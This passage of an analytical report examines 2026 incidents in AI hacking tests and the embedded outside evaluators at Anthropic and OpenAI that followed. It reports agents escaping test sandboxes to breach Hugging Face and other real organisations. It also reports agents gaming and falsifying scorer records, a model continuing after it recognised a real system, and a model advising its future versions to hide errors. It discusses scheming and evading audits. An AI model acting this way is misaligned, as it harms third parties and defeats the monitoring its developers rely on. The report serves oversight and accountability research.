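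According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models got onto the internet through an unknown flaw in a piece of internal software. They then found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Many of the agents had been given impossible exercises. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

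Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and going online without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the internal software. OpenAI shut that copy down, fixed the flaws it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

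Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement and then disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced the connection the next day.

### Irregular's tests

The announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the access.

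All six runs used a test environment from Irregular, a security firm that developers hire to find out how well their models can hack. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a "misunderstanding" between the two companies had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's data. Claude recognised that the system was real but carried on. In another test, a newer model stopped when it realised that it was dealing with a real system.

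OpenAI and Meta also reported that their models had broken into a real organisation during Irregular's tests.

Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers normally check that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real company, but missed this one because the website was obscure. The firm typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of thousands of simulations. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in. Ordinary security monitoring was little help because it raises an alarm whenever a model hacks something, and the models in these tests are instructed to hack. Irregular also argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, since real attackers have it.

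Anthropic's figures support the claim that the incidents were hard to spot. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so someone who read 5,000 transcripts at random would have had about a one in five chance of finding any of them. But a check of the test machines' internet access before the tests began would not have depended on chance.

Security experts were unimpressed by Irregular's account. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward complained that the post gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the fixes and offered no way to verify them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. Irregular also didn't say how many incidents there had been. The short deadlines are a better excuse, but the developers may have set them, in which case a tester who asked for an extra week to check its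 equipment might have lost the work to a faster competitor.

Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, because a government tester had a similar accident. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access but didn't tell them how they could use it. It identified 19 occasions on which agents went beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI (2026). The institute noticed within three days and contained the activity about an hour later. It then published the number of incidents, the models involved and the detection times, and promised an independent review.

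### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July METR proposed that independent researchers investigate such incidents. The Decoder reported that a full investigation would establish what the agents did and why, trace the behaviour to their training, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months.

The next day METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrower inquiry. The investigators would answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. They would not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes or the training that had produced the behaviour. This left out the parts of METR's proposal that could have traced the behaviour to its training or found fault with OpenAI's response. The inquiry still gave the public an outside account within a month.

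Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. Redwood, another AI safety organisation, published the report jointly with METR. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts selected more broadly, some of them already in the first set. Without the second set, the investigators would have had to describe the attack from a sample picked by the company they were investigating.

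METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent coordinated others, giving them hundreds of assignments. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents had found a universal cheat for their exercises within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept it.

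OpenAI and the investigators disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their exercises, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would stop an agent that wants answers but not one trying to fool whatever checks its work.

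OpenAI and the investigators also differ over whether the agents altered the evidence. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified part of the record of what they did. All these falsifications were small experiments aimed at the automated scorer, not at people. The two may mean different logs, but someone who read only OpenAI's report would probably think the records were intact.

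METR's independence had limits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR says the report acknowledges every removal that was important to its conclusions, such as some details of how the prototype was trained and used. METR also admits it was aware that developers might stop inviting investigators in, and that this affected its judgement calls about drafting and redactions. The Gujarat auditors faced a similar pressure because they feared losing a client's fees. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about the pressure makes it more trustworthy than an investigator that hid it.

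Another weakness was that the investigators had too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on that model. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

### What changed, and when

| 2026 | Incidents and investigations | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| April | The earliest breaches in Irregular's tests go unnoticed | Anthropic starts a security drive and freezes changes to its training environments for about a month |
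| 26 June to 7 July | OpenAI's agents take over internal software | OpenAI fixes the flaws it found and resumes testing |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None, as OpenAI hasn't noticed |
| 20 to 25 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents | OpenAI stops ExploitGym, then all training and use of the prototype |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review | Anthropic stops all hacking tests the same day |
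| 29 July to 16 August | METR and Redwood investigate | Both developers work on containment and monitoring |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | OpenAI sets out new rules for tests, monitoring and incidents |
| 31 August | Anthropic plans a review by METR | Anthropic announces that it has resumed tests under new rules |

OpenAI now bars its riskiest tests from reaching the internet, even indirectly. It has extended the automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. Staff receive the most serious alerts at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also says it was developing many of the training methods in its plan well before the incident.

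Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside firms' hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. The company also suspended some of the riskier trial-and-error training of its models for several weeks. Outside testers must now keep tests offline by default, verify the setup before each test, confirm that the task is possible, and monitor the model as it works.

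Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Anthropic dates this drive to early April, and most teams had met its goals by early summer, but ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the engineers' move as part of the response to the incidents. Anthropic says it began the drive because attackers would want to steal its new Mythos model and because its own use of AI agents was growing. It concedes that the drive overlooked outside firms' tests.

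### How much did the accidents explain?

The best evidence for the accident explanation comes from comparing OpenAI's responses to two failures. On 27 June its staff knew that agents in an ExploitGym test were misusing internal software, and they let the test continue. On 20 July they blocked the test completely, and five days later OpenAI stopped training the prototype. The agents had done far more damage by then, but a victim outside the company had also gone to the authorities. OpenAI made repairs after the June failure, which it could deal with privately, but reorganised after the July failure, when it no longer could.

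Anthropic's hacking tests stopped because of an accident at another company. Its own breaches had gone unnoticed for up to three months, and might have remained so if OpenAI had kept quiet. After Anthropic alerted Irregular, Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July about the breach by OpenAI's models.

There is less evidence that intermediaries designed the reforms. METR proposed independent investigations a week after OpenAI disclosed the accident, and OpenAI agreed to one the next day. CrowdStrike, a security company, checked OpenAI's main findings and helped it identify changes. But Anthropic wrote the new rules for outside testers itself, and Irregular promised its white paper on safe testing only after the breaches. In their accounts, the companies do not credit any intermediary with proposing the 30-minute rule or the offline default beforehand.

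METR's larger contribution was to give outsiders facts that didn't depend entirely on OpenAI's account. Evaluators who tested only finished models would have missed the incident, because a prototype was the main cause. Some may get closer access in future, since Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to embed evaluators.

Intermediaries also helped create the conditions for these accidents. Seven of the twelve safety policies that METR compared in 2025 call for tests that draw out a model's full capabilities, which in hacking tests usually means removing safeguards. Developers still need to know what a model can do before they release it, but the policies focused more on what the tests would reveal than on what the models might do during them.

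Anthropic's April drive fits neither explanation well. By its own account, the company saw a growing danger and moved staff before any public accident. Anthropic gave that account after the breaches, when it had good reason to show that it had been careful. But pausing most new features would have been expensive, which makes it less likely that the company acted only for appearances.

### The testing incidents under the four tests

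The developers made a substantial sacrifice by pausing training as well as testing. OpenAI's loss was limited because it had never planned to sell the prototype, but it also stopped work on models derived from it.

OpenAI changed its on-call staff's authority over suspicious tests, at least on paper. In June they could let such a test run, but now they have to justify letting it continue. Anthropic's largest staff move was temporary and came before the incidents.

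It is too early to say whether the new rules will last. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed its hacking tests and most of the suspended training. OpenAI's 30-minute rule will be harder to follow when an ambiguous alert interrupts an important training run while a competitor is about to release a model.

Outsiders could count later breaches, but a fall in the number would be hard to interpret because some victims don't notice them. OpenAI reports, from its own preliminary measurement, that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym when it ran them with the instructions and software from ChatGPT. The July tests ran without those protections. It would be more convincing if an outside team planted a simulated escape in a developer's tests without warning and timed how long the staff took to stop it.

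## Accenture inside Anthropic: a consultancy as evaluator

On 12 September 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic announced that it had resumed its hacking tests under new rules, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way for outsiders to check whether AI companies follow such rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that the industry should improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage.

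As a first step, he wanted each leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. Anthropic would do this whether or not its competitors did. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that such evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. If that worked, decoupling would be much harder to hide. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman backed the idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too.

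Amodei cited banking as a precedent, because regulators' supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But those supervisors answer to the regulator, and the bank can't replace them with friendlier ones. Amodei's pledge left each developer free to choose its evaluators. He had named METR as an example, but the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced, six days later, was the consultancy Accenture.

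### The agreement of 18 September

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will evaluate and red-team models, test their safeguards, and run alignment assessments, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The announcement also describes what embedded evaluators in general can do, such as observing a model during training, following release decisions and talking directly to employees.

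Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in "building capacity in this area". Neither figure is a fee, and the announcement doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture, since capacity could include recruitment, training and computing power. Accenture's spending looks more like an investment in a new line of business. The agreement isn't exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

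Anthropic pays Accenture directly but doesn't think this arrangement should be permanent. In June, it had proposed funding independent evaluation from pooled or government sources, The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports. Until such a system exists, Anthropic plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators. It also acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings.

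### Customer, seller and evaluator

Accenture and Anthropic already did a lot of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a multi-year partnership in which Accenture would set up a practice built around Claude, train about 30,000 of its staff to use it, and give tens of thousands of its developers access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to the joint press release, reprinted in CIO&Leader's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Multi-Year Partnership to Drive Enterprise AI Innovation*, the companies would also develop products together for banks, hospitals and other regulated clients. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture had the largest deployment of Claude Code when it became Anthropic's evaluator.

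The companies describe the partnership in terms of people and products, and they don't appear to have published its value in dollars. But the roles alone show how a damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture:

| Accenture's role | What it does | What a damaging report could cost it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Supplies Claude Code to its developers | It might have to restrict or replace the tool |
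| Adviser and seller | Helps businesses adopt Claude | Clients might postpone their projects |
| Product partner | Develops Claude products with Anthropic | Banks and hospitals might lose interest |
| Evaluator | Tests Anthropic's models and safeguards | Anthropic might end or shrink the contract |

The pollution auditors in Gujarat mainly had to worry about the last row. In their calculation, an honest report risked the client's future business, *qV*, and a false one risked a penalty, *dP*. Accenture has a further cost to consider, which we can call *h*: the profit it would lose on its Claude projects if its own report put clients off. If it does the same tests either way, honesty pays better when

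*dP* > *qV* + *h*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the evaluation contract is worth $100 million in future profit to Accenture. An unfavorable report would carry a 20% chance of losing the contract and would also cost Accenture $30 million in lost Claude projects, so reporting a problem honestly would cost it $50 million on average. If hiding the problem would cost Accenture $500 million if exposed, honest reporting would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure were above 10%.

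If a common fund paid for the evaluation and an independent body chose the evaluator, Anthropic could no longer drop Accenture, so *q* would fall to zero. But the $30 million loss would remain, and the chance of exposure would still have to be above 6%. If Accenture instead gave up its Claude business and kept the present contract, the threshold would fall to 4%. With these numbers, the sales partnership is a bigger problem than the fee, and pooled funding, the reform that Anthropic favours, would leave the partnership in place.

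The relationship also gives Accenture some protection, because Anthropic would hesitate to dismiss an evaluator that is also one of its most important customers. A small testing firm has no such leverage over a developer. There is also no public evidence that Accenture has softened a finding.

### The researchers' letter

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Collecting that many signatures usually takes more than a day, so the letter was probably not a response to the choice of Accenture. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists three minimum conditions from the letter.

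According to the letter, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator. Accenture seems to meet this condition, since it is a separate company with its own shareholders and neither it nor Anthropic has described any arrangement that would give Anthropic control.

It also says that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with these companies. Accenture fails this condition. A practice with about 30,000 trained staff is significant even for a large consultancy, and Anthropic called the December deal a major expansion.

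Finally, the letter rules out any payment or other reward that depends on what the evaluator finds. Nothing in the announced terms ties Accenture's fee to its conclusions, so the agreement as written probably complies. But "reward" could also cover future business. If Anthropic renewed the contract only after favourable reports, or brought Accenture more clients because the two companies got along well, the effect would be much the same as a bonus, and outsiders would struggle to prove this was happening.

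In October, Anthropic said it expected evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it has a harder time claiming operational independence because tens of thousands of its developers use Anthropic's product at work.

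Accenture could reduce the conflict by separating Faculty from the people who sell Claude and giving it its own budget and pay that doesn't depend on their sales. However, the two sides are closely linked at a senior level. When Accenture agreed to buy Faculty in January 2026, it said Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, would become Accenture's chief technology officer, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026).

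### Why a developer might want a consultancy

The obvious reason to use a consultancy as an evaluator is its staff. Faculty had about 400 people when Accenture agreed to buy it. A team of thirty could have read more of the Hugging Face transcripts than METR and Redwood's three investigators did, and questioned more OpenAI employees in the same six days.

A consultancy can also pay its staff from client fees, while the specialist evaluators are mostly small nonprofits. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says the problem is "as always" money, and that evaluation needs a viable business model. Accenture can hire without waiting for a donor, and it can offer a career to people who would otherwise work for a developer.

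Anthropic argues that Accenture understands how businesses use AI. This could be valuable because test results often don't carry over to other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure tests reveal much beyond their specific conditions (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Accenture has seen AI models at work in many companies, so it should know which tests resemble real use. It would be well placed to notice, for example, that a model behaves properly in a short conversation but ignores a restriction after three days of work on a bank's accounts.

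That knowledge helps less with the dangers that prompted Amodei's pledge. Experience with client projects would have been little help in predicting how an unreleased prototype would behave in the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Faculty's technical record is a better answer, though the business press mostly describes its work building AI systems. Bloomberg reports that it worked closely with the British government. eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* describes its work for the drug company Novartis and its reputation for systems that are "safe and ethical by design". An engineer who has built safeguards for a hospital will know some of the ways they fail. But detecting whether a frontier model behaves differently when it recognises a test is a much newer problem, and client work is weaker evidence of skill at that.

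Still, Accenture bought a specialist firm instead of renaming its existing advisers. This compares well with the total quality management boom, when many consultancies selling the programme knew little about its technical side.

Nonprofit evaluators also have critics. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, although METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. If the only alternative to a consultancy is two or three small groups whose members all know one another, Accenture could bring in people with fewer personal ties to the developers, even if the firm has more commercial ties.

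### Selling the same service to the next developer

Accenture wants to sell embedded evaluation to other developers, and they will notice how it treats Anthropic. A consultancy that publishes an embarrassing report about its first client may find it harder to get a second. It could avoid this without lying if it spent more time on questions where the client expects to do well, or delivered the worst findings privately and published the milder ones.

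The wish to sell widely could also affect the design of the service. A consultancy makes more money from a method it can reuse than from one it has to reinvent for each client. Reuse also has benefits for evaluation, because running the same tests at five developers would allow comparisons that no single developer could make. But every client would have to accept the method, so the most reluctant one could set the limit on access or on what Accenture publishes.

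A reputation for strictness would help an evaluator if someone other than the developers decided whose reports counted. An insurer might refuse a discount to a developer whose evaluator had missed an obvious fault, and investors might also penalize such a developer. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had a strong interest in showing investors a credible outside check. But investors mostly care about losses to the company, and they would struggle to judge whether an alignment assessment was thorough.

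The most likely way to catch a weak report is for another evaluator to repeat part of the work, as college engineers did in Gujarat. Anthropic expects developers to use several evaluators at once. If METR, or another group with no business tied to Claude, repeated a random tenth of Faculty's tests and published any differences, Accenture would have much more reason to report accurately. Neither Anthropic nor Accenture has announced anything like this.

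OpenAI at least partly kept its side of the September pledge without using a consultancy. In November it chose METR and three other specialist organisations as evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the limits on their access, so independence was still in question even without a commercial partner. But OpenAI's choice shows that a developer could find willing evaluators outside the consulting industry.

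### Findings so far

Accenture does not appear to have published any findings about Anthropic's models by early December 2026. In mid-October, Anthropic gave METR nearly the same access as its own risk staff. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic's other partnerships, including the one with Faculty, were still at an early stage, with narrower access and publication rights. So a month after Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator, Accenture did not yet have the kind of access the pledge described.

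Amodei (2026) wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The lack of a report from Accenture by early December isn't suspicious in itself, since the agreement was less than three months old. METR's own report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and found that the company was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's project had begun well before the September pledge, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

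Outsiders can't tell whether Accenture has found nothing serious, hasn't finished, or has told Anthropic something that Accenture isn't allowed to publish. Anthropic could resolve some of this uncertainty by publishing Accenture's contract, or at least the rules on what Accenture may report and when.

### The Accenture agreement under the four tests

Anthropic said it would keep training and releasing frontier models while it worked with evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. This is consistent with Amodei's proposal for a slower pace rather than a halt. But it means the agreement itself did not require Anthropic to give up a model or a launch date, and no delay is known to have resulted from Accenture's work.

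Each company expects to put in an average of at least $200 million a year, but outsiders would need yearly figures to see whether the companies do. Neither company has said that Faculty can delay a release or require a fix. If Faculty found that a safeguard was failing a week before a launch, Anthropic's managers would apparently decide what to do.

Nobody knows yet whether the arrangement will last. The first real test would come if Accenture wanted to publish something that could drive customers away from both companies. Amodei has since proposed a law that would include embedded evaluators, which could make it harder for Anthropic to abandon the practice, but not necessarily to replace one evaluator with another.

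There are no public results yet. One way to get some would be to give Faculty and a nonprofit evaluator copies of the same model, in which a third party had planted several faults, then publish how many each team found and how long it took. This would show whether Accenture's larger staff makes it better at finding problems. The test would reveal less about Accenture's willingness to report them, because a planted fault wouldn't threaten anybody's sales.

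## METR, Apollo Research and others inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The other organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI let in that autumn were much smaller than Accenture. METR and Apollo Research had tested the companies' models for years, and both had concluded that they could learn only a limited amount from a model that a developer gave them shortly before release.

### What a finished model can't show

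Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models before release, but not always much time to test them. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports METR's complaint that the evaluation of o3, a 2025 model, was rushed, and METR's view that testing capabilities before release is not enough "by itself".

More time would not have solved the whole problem. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. A scheming model has a reason to behave well in tests, so a good result could mean either that the model is trustworthy or that it recognised the test.

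Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* argues for training-run assessments. Evaluators would examine the tasks and rewards that a developer used in training, the model's attempts at those tasks, and intermediate versions of the model. They would also check how the developer responded to warning signs.

Suppose a training exercise accidentally gives a model full marks for deleting a test that its code fails. The developer notices the model discussing this trick in its written reasoning and penalises any mention of it. The finished model never mentions the trick. An evaluator who sees only that model can't easily tell whether it stopped cheating or just stopped writing about it, but one who also has the training records can count how often it deleted the test.

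OpenAI has disclosed that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Tests before release also miss what models do inside the company. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could assess the danger from agents already working inside the companies.

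### What the evaluators asked for

Apollo Research wants outsiders either to assess training runs or to verify what developers claim about their own training. Under its published rules, Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer, refuses work that would misrepresent its results, and shares sensitive information with as few of its staff as practical. The last rule matters to developers, who worry about losing trade secrets.

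METR published its own proposals on 14 October 2026. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and the limits on its access. According to Mother Jones, METR thought evaluators running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

### Four levels of assurance

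Access is useful only for what it lets an evaluator rule out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that make this explicit.

| Level | Length | Typical access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, and some internal information about it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice |
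| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Carelessness, and cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, all relevant staff, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
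| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, plus inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of |

An AAL-2 auditor sees the company's own records of how it used its computer chips, but has to assume the company is not deceiving the auditor. If the company used a tenth of its chips for a secret training run and attributed that use to customers, the auditor would probably miss it. An AAL-3 auditor would have detailed logs that are hard to forge, and should notice a large run.

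Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the time, they thought AAL-3 was very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-3 also requires somebody other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

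The paper's many contributors include people from METR, Apollo, Transluce and AIUC, all of which could gain work if developers took its advice. But the paper also plainly lists what the affordable audits can't detect, which an organisation that only wanted to sell audits would have little reason to do.

### Six people from METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

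Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the bottom tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish, so the public might never see a harsh review from them. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the bottom tier with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

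Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators published. An unnamed source then told the agency that Anthropic had become more open. If the source is right, these terms include a concession to METR that Anthropic had not initially wanted to make.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. It gave each of four organisations a different question, according to *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (ITPro) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

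Apollo is to place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions, that strong tests don't draw out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

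Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after their main training. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help monitor and debug training runs.

Apollo has described its terms in the most detail, so they are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
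| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Relevant code, data, training records and intermediate models |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model design | Information that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
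| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages them | OpenAI chooses the staff, and Apollo can suggest names |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions |

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact anything simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and will list the questions it couldn't assess. These protections are valuable because readers will at least know where the gaps are.

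The rule on what employees say is more restrictive. Apollo can publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a monitor's alarms for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it finds the ignored alarms in records it is allowed to see. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and its effect on the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

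This rule is defensible because an engineer can misremember or see only part of what happened, and a published rumour would be unfair to the company. But private interviews are most useful for learning things the company would rather not confirm.

Letting OpenAI choose the employees makes this worse. If 10 of 200 relevant employees knew about a problem and Apollo interviewed 20 of the 200 at random, it would have about a two in three chance of interviewing at least one of the 10. If OpenAI picked the 20, the chance could be anything from zero to 100%, and Apollo wouldn't know what it was.

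### How much assurance does each arrangement offer?

Neither company appears to have claimed an assurance level, so the placements here are the author's judgement, based on the announced terms rather than on how the work has gone.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic fits AAL-2. METR can examine the whole company, and its ongoing access to staff and internal systems comes close to AAL-3. But AAL-3 also requires several auditors with long-term engagements, as well as full access to every model, and Anthropic does not give METR access to the models' design.

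Apollo's work at OpenAI meets AAL-2 in some respects. Apollo had four months of access to training records and intermediate models, far more than an ordinary pre-release test provides. But the work covers only four claims and gives little information about the rest of the company, so as an assessment of OpenAI as a whole, it falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

METR's assessment of the large training run falls in the same range for the same reason. Transluce's is closer to AAL-1 because it covers one set of tests, and OpenAI approves in advance which models, documents and researchers Transluce can consult. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work is better described as technical help than as an audit.

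### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report by NPR, quotes several critics who think OpenAI's terms fall well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation. This would be a serious obstacle for an employee who wanted to raise a concern privately.

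OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said they can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

Ahmad's point has some merit. A team that concentrates on one training run may learn more about it than a team that can look anywhere in the company, and four groups with different skills can cover more than one group can. But Altman promised the access an employee has, and an employee doesn't need the company's approval for each colleague she talks to. The lack of standards can't explain the difference either, because Anthropic faced the same lack a month earlier and offered more access.

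OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. He was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to, but thought it had not kept that pledge.

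### The dismissals in October

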